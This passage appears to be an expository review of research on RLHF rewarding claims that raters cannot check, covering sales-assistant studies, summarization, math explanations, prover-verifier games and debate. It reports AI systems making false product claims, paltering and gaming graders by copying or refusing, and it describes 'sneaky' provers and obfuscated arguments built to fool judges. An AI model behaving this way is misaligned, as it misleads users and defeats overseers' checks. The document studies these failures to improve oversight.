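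Some of the disagreement arose because the people saw only the question and the answer, not the product information given to the assistant. Paltering means leaving out something important, which nobody can recognize without knowing what information was available. The instructions for weasel words are also a problem because they list "might" and "could" as signs, and honest statements of uncertainty use the same words. The increase in unverified claims is therefore the best supported of the four, and the increase in weasel words is the least supported.

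### An index of indifference to truth

Liang and colleagues also wanted to distinguish an assistant that is mistaken from one whose claims no longer depend on what it believes. Their Bullshit Index compares the model's internal probability that a statement is true with what it tells the customer:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (M₁ − M₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the average belief for statements the assistant presents as true, and M₀ is the average for those it presents as false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements presented as true. An index near 0 means claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

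Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to four televisions having 8K screens, so the standard deviation σ is 0.316. If it answers yes for the first two and no for the others, its mean belief is M₁ = 0.8 for the yes answers and M₀ = 0.2 for the no answers, and the share of yes answers is q = 0.5. Then r = 0.6 / 0.316 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the index is 0.05. Now suppose its beliefs stay the same, but it answers yes for every television except the third. M₁ falls to 0.567, M₀ rises to 0.3 and q rises to 0.75, so r = 0.267 / 0.316 × 0.433 = 0.37 and the index rises to 0.63.

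In Marketplace the index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after RLHF. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by asking it a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature and recording the probability of "yes". The trained models claimed features far more often even when this probability was low. Liang and colleagues infer that training weakened the link between belief and claim more than it damaged the beliefs. The measure of belief is crude, though, because the question offered only yes and no, even for features that the data did not specify.

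A low index does not guarantee honesty. An assistant that reversed every answer in the first example would also score 0.05, because the formula uses the absolute value of r. The index is also hard to interpret when beliefs barely vary. GPT-4o scored 0.987 on BullshitEval, but that test used only true statements about a product's weaknesses and recorded whether the assistant disclosed them. If a model believed nearly all of them, its beliefs would vary too little to show whether its disclosures followed them.

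*The Polite Liar (2025)*, a philosophical essay, makes the stronger claim that truth has no influence on the rewards in RLHF. The Marketplace results are less extreme, since after training the assistant still claimed a feature more often when it was present (97.8%) than when it was absent (67.9%). The statistical association between the product data and the assistant's claims roughly halved, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

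### Which of these claims are uncheckable?

The customer who gave the rating could not check any claim about a hidden feature, whether true or false. Like the QuALITY experiment, Marketplace therefore cannot show a shift from checkable to uncheckable claims, but it does show which uncheckable claims the policy came to make more often.

Unverified claims are mostly specific and falsifiable. For example, a customer who unpacks the microwave will find out whether it has a quick-start button. Paltering consists of true statements, and a customer might be able to confirm each one without noticing what was left out. Only the other two categories resemble the vague remarks in the code-review example. "Likely to have HDR" is hard to refute with a single television, and much empty rhetoric is a matter of taste. In Marketplace, these two categories grew less than paltering and unverified claims. The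 study counted answers with at least one instance of a category, so the counts do not show what share of claims each category makes up.

The vaguer categories also did less measurable harm. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its utility. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required 8K screen and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

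After RLHF, paltering was associated with 0.89 lower utility and unverified claims with 0.53 lower utility, holding the other categories fixed. Weasel words and empty rhetoric had no significant association with utility. Before RLHF, the differences were 0.49 for paltering and 0.58 for unverified claims. The products may explain part of these associations. If a cheap product lacks the required feature, the assistant has a reason to palter and the customer could make a bad purchase.

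### How closely the task resembles real selling

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reported a much smaller effect in a similar experiment. El and Zou trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the models learned from the winners. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to at most 1.43% for one model and from 2.28% to at most 2.60% for the other. In a test with people, one model's pitches from after training beat its pitches from before training in 56.2% of comparisons.

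One set of pitches for a watch case shows both vague and specific additions. The original pitch made no claim about the material. After one kind of training, the model promised "high-quality materials", and after another it described the case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. El and Zou counted misrepresentations, so their count may miss many vague claims like "high-quality materials".

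The difference in scale probably has to do with the tasks. A pitch writer can choose among a product's real strengths, while the Marketplace assistant has to answer a question about one required feature. When the cheapest product lacks that feature, the honest answer disappoints the customer. El and Zou also instructed their models to stay truthful.

Both experiments relied on simulated customers. In Marketplace, the simulated customer chose the same store as most people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, but ten is a small sample, and people in such a study are not spending their own money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated replies with 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. Among people who did not buy, 25.1% of the real replies expressed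 resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and the real ones 45%. Training on simulated approval may therefore reward pressure that would drive real customers away.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a commercial sales agent with safeguards that the Marketplace assistant lacked. Tannenbaum's company sells Javo and tested it on 100 websites. Its training favored replies that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy. Like the Marketplace reward, this signal comes before the buyer knows whether the product is suitable. But the training also included 34,000 examples that taught constraints, such as making no claims absent from the catalog, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. Tannenbaum reports that returns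 and unsupported claims stayed within preset limits. A reward for sales may do less damage when other parts of the system restrict what the agent can claim.

### Rating the purchase after the outcome

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues proposed collecting the customer's rating later. Under ordinary RLHF, the rating depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation with a false claim. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and then the customer rates the service. The simulator does not use the conversation to determine the outcome, so an exaggerated description cannot improve it.

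The researchers tested partial hindsight, where the customer learns whether the purchased product has the required feature, and oracle hindsight, where the customer receives the full information. The table compares partial hindsight with immediate ratings for Llama-2-7B under two training algorithms. PPO trains on new answers scored by a reward model, and DPO trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Satisfaction here runs from −1 to 1.

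| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility, and it scores −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they required, while giving almost perfect ratings. Hindsight still helped when the small assistant model itself simulated the outcomes. Although these simulations were less accurate, utility under PPO was 0.12.

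Liang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half of whom used the assistant trained on immediate ratings and half the one trained with partial hindsight. The participants shopped for an assigned product, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the service again.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
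| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

This comparison nearly provides the control missing from the category counts, because the starting model, task and algorithm were the same and the main difference was what the grader knew. Reinforcement learning with better-informed ratings did not lower utility in the same way, which supports the view that the customer's ignorance caused the false assurances. But the researchers did not count the four categories for the models trained with hindsight, so those models may have used just as much empty rhetoric while giving accurate answers about the required feature.

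Partial hindsight also leaves some claims uncheckable. In one scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight presented the $950 one as the only suitable choice. After buying it, the customer could confirm that the racks were adjustable but could not tell from the outcome that the cheaper model would also have worked, so they could not penalize the false claim in their rating. The purchase had a utility of 0.81, so the customer lost much less than they would have by buying an unsuitable machine.

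### When the outcome comes too late

A purchase in Marketplace has a quick and clear outcome. Much other advice does not, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for decisions with many stages. Their theory puts a limit on the error from stopping early. If the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

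γ^(N+1) × (R − r) / (1 − γ)

Here R and r are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 when N is 0 and about 0.09 when N is 50. After one step, a rater can see most of what matters about a product that either has a feature or lacks it, but might need to wait years to judge a course meant to lead to a better job.

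Simulation avoids the wait but needs a source of facts. In Marketplace the source is the product table, which a developer could also use to check the assistant's claims directly, as fact-checked rewards do. Where nobody knows the facts, the simulated outcome is a guess. The assistant cannot influence that guess through its conversation with the customer, but training will still favor products that work well in simulation but not in reality. Hindsight also does little to discourage claims without a definite outcome, such as a promise that a car has charm.

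Real outcomes can be slow to appear, even for a company that measures them carefully. Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations made up to 30 days after the trial from sales, which is long enough for a buyer to discover that a sofa doesn't fit. On the three financial-advice websites in the trial, the main measure was booked consultations, but a client may not learn for decades whether the retirement advice was good.

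## Summaries and explanations whose errors are hard to find

When outcomes come too late, developers can instead help graders find the flaws in an output before they rate it. Summaries are a convenient test because the grader has the source and could in principle check every claim against it, though checking takes effort and people miss flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to point out the flaws that people miss.

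### Critiques as help for graders

Saunders and colleagues collected over 6,000 requests, each for a summary of one aspect of a text. One request was for the setting of a story about a quiet king. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, it is set in a video game. The researchers trained each model to imitate both summaries and critiques that people had written.

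In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. The summaries were written by the model, by people doing their best, or by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half the labelers also saw eight critiques written by the model, and they found about 50% more flaws than the others. With the critiques, labelers found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

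Labelers who were shown eight suggestions might have accepted bad ones. To test this, the people who had deliberately hidden flaws in the summaries checked whether labelers found them. Labelers found the hidden flaws 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The same people considered 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest, though most concerned minor flaws, often omissions. Even so, unassisted labelers had given high ratings to summaries whose flaws they could have found in the text, and training on such ratings would have rewarded those flaws.

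Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different sizes. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the strongest. Because larger models might simply write better summaries, the researchers then looked only at summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw, and had each model criticize the summaries of all the others. People rated every model's critiques as helpful less often when a larger model had written the summary. Known flaws were therefore harder to point out in larger models' summaries. Larger models were also better critics, and their critiques improved faster than their own summaries became harder to criticize.

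A model can also judge that a summary is flawed without being able to give a reason. A grader can check a critique against the text but can do little with an unexplained judgment. To compare the two, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries, then chose one using either the model's own estimate of which was more likely to be flawed or people's ratings of how serious the flaws in the model's critiques were. The estimates selected better summaries than the critiques did, and the difference did not shrink with model size. The researchers infer that the models had relevant knowledge they did not express, but note that a model might recognize the writing style of a careless labeler and guess that the summary is poor without having noticed any particular flaw. On two of four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the estimates.

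None of these models was trained on a grader's rewards. The difference between small and large models therefore comes from capability, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether it would persist under reinforcement learning. They also expected imitation to keep the critic from writing critiques that no person would write. Later critics for code were trained on rewards and lacked this safeguard.

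### Details that the source does not settle

Researchers call an addition like the Chinese vaccine trials in the Ebola example an extrinsic statement. Summarization models often learn to add such plausible details by imitating the summaries in their training data. For example, XSum, a widely used collection of BBC articles, treats the first sentence of each article as the summary of the rest. Journalists put facts in that sentence that they don't repeat, so the remaining text fully supports only about 20% of these summaries.

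Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tried to train this habit away. Their grader was a classifier that estimates the probability that the article entails the summary, which means that if the article is true, the summary must be too. The reward was the logarithm of this probability, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Extrinsic statements fail this test just as contradictions do, so the policy gained nothing by adding details that the grader could not confirm. The table shows the results for the largest policy, which has 11 billion parameters.

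| Measure | Before training | Strong drift penalty | Weak drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the grader accepted | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Summaries people judged fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Summaries people judged to cover the important points | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Share of the summary's words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

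People were much stricter than the grader, but with the weak penalty their acceptance rate rose by 29 points, almost as much as the grader's 31, so most of the higher reward reflected better summaries. The remaining errors were mainly of a kind that the grader missed. A majority of raters still judged 39 of 100 sampled summaries unsupported, and 28 of these contained a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One called a man the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues accept that the title was right but count it as an error because the article didn't mention his job, so readers could not confirm it there.

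The researchers examined 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported, to see how the policy satisfied the grader. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail. For example, one summary first said that two people were arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" and later said only that they were arrested. In 13 cases it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. The new wording is vaguer but easier to confirm. Vagueness therefore does not always make a claim uncheckable, and a strict grader can encourage it too.

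### Copying as the safest answer

A sentence copied from the source is the easiest to confirm. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a method for checking summaries with questions and answers, noted that factual errors become more common as models reword more. A model can therefore appear to become more accurate just by copying more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested for this by comparing summarization systems with a control that copied as much as they did. Several recent methods for improving accuracy did not consistently beat the control.

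Roit and colleagues' policy used more words from the article, but the average length of the passages it copied stayed at about one word. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found far more copying in a related task, where a policy answers questions from passages supplied by a search system. Its reward was the share of sentences that a grader found supported by the passages. If s_c is the share of copied sentences that pass, s_a the share of the policy's own sentences that pass, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied, then

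reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Suppose a grader passes 95% of the sentences a policy copies and 80% of the sentences it writes itself. If the policy copies 40% of its sentences, its reward is 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. If it copies 80%, the reward rises to 0.92, although its own sentences are no more reliable. Human labelers also found a gap between the two kinds of sentence. In one set of answers, they labeled 12.2% of the models' own sentences as unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones.

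Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, then tried two common defenses, restricting more tightly how far the policy may drift from the original model and penalizing copying. They call a sentence vacuous if the grader accepts it based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the expected short answer appeared in the output.

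| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with drift restriction | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

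Plain GRPO nearly reached the maximum reward with answers of about 14 words, most of them copied. With the restriction, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the policy declined to answer most questions. In each case, the reward rose while the answers became less useful.

Pham and colleagues' grader rejected any claim it could not confirm, so the policy moved away from uncheckable claims and toward sentences that were almost certain to pass.

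As a remedy, Pham and colleagues gave credit only to sentences that the policy had written itself, that were not vacuous and that the passages supported. GRPO compares whole answers, which would let a copied sentence in a good answer share the credit, so they compared each sentence with the other sentences sampled for the same question. They tested four models on five collections of questions. At the median, the error rate of the policy's own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. Two LLM judges rated the resulting answers about equal overall to the original model's. A similar trade-off between accuracy and detail arises in rewarding long factual answers that don't start from a fixed set of passages.

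### Measuring whether an explanation exposes an error

A reader given the answer to a math problem has its explanation but no source to check the answer against. A good explanation should help the reader accept right answers and reject wrong ones, a property Zhu and colleagues call error verifiability. To measure it, they have raters judge each answer first without its explanation and then with it, and record how often the second verdict is correct.

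They calculate this share separately for four groups of answers, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater accepted it without the explanation. The balanced score is the plain average of the four shares. The table shows them for the openly available model Tulu3.1-8B on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The first column of results is for the model after it had learned to imitate example answers, and the second is after further training on preferences between answers.

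| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Correct verdicts with it, after imitation | Correct verdicts with it, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right | Accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |

After imitation, the balanced score was (0.717 + 0.872 + 0.872 + 0.955) / 4 = 0.854. After preference training, it was (0.602 + 0.824 + 0.889 + 0.977) / 4 = 0.823. A rater who accepted every answer would score (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, no matter how often the model was right. That rater would have an ordinary accuracy of 90% if the model was right 90% of the time.

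At this stage, the balanced score fell only on GSM8K. It rose on the other three benchmarks, both for Tulu and for a second model family, OLMo2. But in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, raters with the explanation became worse at recognizing wrong answers, averaged over the two groups of wrong answers, and better at recognizing right answers that they had rejected without the explanation. Preference training thus seems to have made the explanations more persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removes signs of error.

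The drop on wrong answers may also have occurred because the remaining errors were on harder problems. Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66% to 82% at this stage, so the problems it still got wrong were probably harder, and errors on hard problems are difficult to spot in any style. Wen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing wrong answers to the same questions, but Zhu and colleagues did not. The measurements also vary. The final Tulu model scores 0.839 on GSM8K in the comparison of training stages and 0.788 in the comparison with other models. This unexplained difference of 0.051 is larger than the drop of 0.031 after preference training.

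The comparison of seven models produced much larger differences. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers accepted at first, then rejected | Wrong answers rejected both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.723 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.764 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 0.506 | 0.768 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 0.071 | 0.500 |
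| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.263 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 0.223 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 0.157 | 0.355 |

When one of the four most accurate models was wrong, its explanation rarely corrected a mistaken rater and often misled one who had been right. The pattern was similar on most benchmarks. One exception was MATH500, a set of competition problems, where Llama4-Maverick was right 90% of the time and also had the highest balanced score, 0.833.

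These differences are hard to attribute to the explanations alone. A model that is right 98% of the time gets only about four of 200 questions wrong, so a few mistakes in the answer key could change its results considerably. The raters were small language models, which may be unable to recognize a stronger model's errors. They also reasoned before judging the bare answer but had to judge the explained one immediately, so some may have changed a correct verdict because they couldn't reason first.

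Zhu and colleagues chose these conditions because they best matched the verdicts of 19 students who had passed a test in mathematics and English. Each student judged 16 MATH500 answers, half with explanations, without paper or a calculator and in at most four minutes per answer. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four verdicts. The explanations evidently gave little help to people who could work out the problems themselves. The study did not compare answers from different stages of training, so it can't show whether preference training misled the students.

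### What made errors easier to see

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote explanations without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text all lowered the balanced score on GSM8K, by up to 0.080, and had mixed effects elsewhere. The researchers also added expressions of doubt where the model was least confident, but the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. These additions rarely improved the score by more than 0.02, and adding doubt to every explanation worked about as well.

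Two methods that brought in new information did better. In one, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 on the two mathematics benchmarks but gave no consistent gain on factual questions, where the attempts might agree on a false claim and nothing in the text would reveal it. In the other, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in a factual explanation and marked any it found incorrect or unverifiable. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086 on the two factual benchmarks.

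The stronger model's notes are in effect a second grader's report, so their value depends on that model's knowledge. They do show the rater the difference between a false claim and one that nobody has been able to check, which the original explanation does not. Both methods operate on finished answers, and Zhu and colleagues did not train a policy to write this way.

### Training a solver to be easy to check

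In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to explain their solutions clearly. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems, rewarding it only when its final number matched the answer key. Nothing in this reward kept the reasoning readable. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

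Their alternative is a game between a prover, which is the policy, and a verifier, a much smaller language model that grades its solutions. The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round has two stages:

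1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers and solutions from all earlier provers.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles, and its new solutions become part of the verifier's lessons in the next round.

The sneaky prover exists to find the verifier's weaknesses, so that the verifier can learn to resist them before the helpful prover exploits them. The reward depends on the verifier's score relative to the average for the same problem and role. Suppose four solutions receive scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so their relative scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The helpful prover's rewards are then as follows:

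| Relative score | Reward if the solution is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 or −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

For the sneaky prover, the two reward columns are swapped. The helpful prover does best with a right and very convincing solution and worst with a wrong and very convincing one. An unconvincing solution is penalized by 1 even if it is right, more than a wrong solution that is only slightly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because a reward that put correctness first made training less stable. The helpful and sneaky provers then developed different styles, and the verifier could probably tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics.

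Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more correctly from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, although it solved far more problems. This evidence is fairly strong because it comes from about 16,000 judgments by 75 people, who saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

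The wrong solutions also changed. In an early example, the sneaky prover answered a question about lemonade sales with speculation about the seller's motives and the families of women who sell lemonade. In a later one, it worked through a paint-cost problem in orderly steps but gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer used four cans of paint instead of three. The early text is mostly irrelevant and hard to refute, but anyone can check the division in the later one. These are only illustrations, but they suggest that a verifier trained on such attempts can push even a deceptive policy toward specific claims. The specific errors may still be harder for people to notice. In a pilot study, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. But only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline.

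Most of the successful runs used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that, and the solutions again became hard to read with one as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues also removed the roles and rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone. They ended each round when accuracy fell below 20%, which took longer in later rounds as the verifier improved.

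### The cost in accuracy and the need for known answers

Training the prover to be easier to check made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the policy trained only for correctness. They found a larger drop in a smaller experiment of their own. Llama-2-7B reached 57.0% on a set of grade-school problems when trained only for correctness, but 22.3% when trained in a version of the original game.

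They then divided the work between two models. A solver trained for correctness finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy to be convincing. It preserved the answer in 99.8% of cases, and its accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested this division.

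Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to judge. They report only that the text became shorter and more structured, and Zhu and colleagues' rewriting experiments suggest that better structure alone may not help. Kim and Lee also caution that their version of the original game did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain its low accuracy.

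The theory behind these games assumes that the verifier can become perfectly reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) objects that a person may misjudge a check even when it is laid out for them, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question about its own work. So a solution that is easy to check in principle can still mislead a hurried reader.

Both versions of the game also need problems with known answers, because the verifier relies on an answer key to learn that a persuasive solution is wrong. A forecast or a judgment about the quality of a design may have no answer key, so the sneaky prover's most persuasive wrong answers would enter the verifier's training data without reliable labels. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models that learn to explain clearly on problems with known answers will also do so on problems without them, but they trained on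 a single set of math problems and did not test this.

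## Debate training and critics who persuade the judge

Debate relies on an opponent instead of the answer key that prover-verifier games need. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a training game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors.

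An opponent should be able to turn a claim that the judge cannot check into one that the judge can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change that no judge has time to read. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the function step by step and arrives at the right value. The critic disputes a single step, a call to a library function, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

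Much of the early evidence came from experiments on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, in which the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. In several of these experiments, a program marked the quotations that matched the passage, so the judge knew a line was genuine but still had to decide whether it supported the answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win such debates against itself, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to argue without an opponent brought no gain. But judges did almost as well when two models argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so the benefit probably came more from the additional evidence than from refutation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges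 Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage also shrank when judges could read the passage themselves.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people on physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters often avoided precise answers, or made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano found rules to counter both tactics. Debaters had to list explicit claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. For AI debaters, the rules also provide for a saved copy of the debater who made a statement. The opponent can question this copy, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, so a debater who later changes the statement's meaning will contradict the copy in front of the judge.

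These rules did not stop a third tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate, although both know that the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but the debaters cannot factor it. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but would have to factor the number to know which. When the honest debater attacks either half, the dishonest one splits that half in two. Ten rounds of splitting would divide the range into 1,024 parts. If only one part contained a factor, a judge who examined a part at random would find the flaw about once in a thousand attempts.

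The judge cannot reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can look the same. A true conclusion may also depend on dozens of steps all being correct, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them is wrong without being able to name it. For one physics question, the honest argument already had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to recognize the factoring trick, but they saw nothing similar that would distinguish dishonest arguments about physics from honest ones.

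They also describe how to construct an obfuscated argument for almost any answer. The debater picks a related subclaim that is substantial enough to support the answer, probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way, with further subclaims. No step requires knowing where the error lies, so a policy trained to win debates could learn the method without planning a particular lie. Every statement in the resulting argument is definite and falsifiable, but the judge cannot check the argument as a whole.

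### Making the prover find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate as a reply to this problem. The two sides have different tasks:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the argument for its answer into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
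5. The prover breaks this subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

In the last round, the prover's reward is the difference between the person's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and the estimator's probability. The reward is positive if the prover named the right direction of the error and negative otherwise. Earlier rounds use the same rule but compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

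Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. The prover picks one and objects that 90% is too low. The prover earns 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so the average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If all ten subclaims were true, the same objection would earn 0.1 every time. Over many debates, the prover therefore earns more from honest arguments than from obfuscated ones, even though nobody locates a flaw.

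In the original debate game, the critic loses if it cannot find the flaw in an argument. Prover-estimator debate shifts this burden to the prover, which must find a flaw in the estimator's doubts or lose. The prover therefore no longer benefits from making an argument that neither side can check.

This protection also rules out some true arguments. The estimator can give each of ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true and still reject a conclusion that depends on all ten, because those probabilities are consistent with exactly one subclaim being false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. When the conclusion depends on all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. It can be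 lower when the conclusion depends on a majority. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

An honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With two levels, this is 1/64 for the argument about the drug and 1/1,000 for the argument that needs all ten subclaims. Even a correct argument loses on average if it is more delicate than the protocol allows. Many of the long chains in the physics debates would probably fail for this reason. The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but it does not give the judge a way to recognize the true arguments that resemble them.

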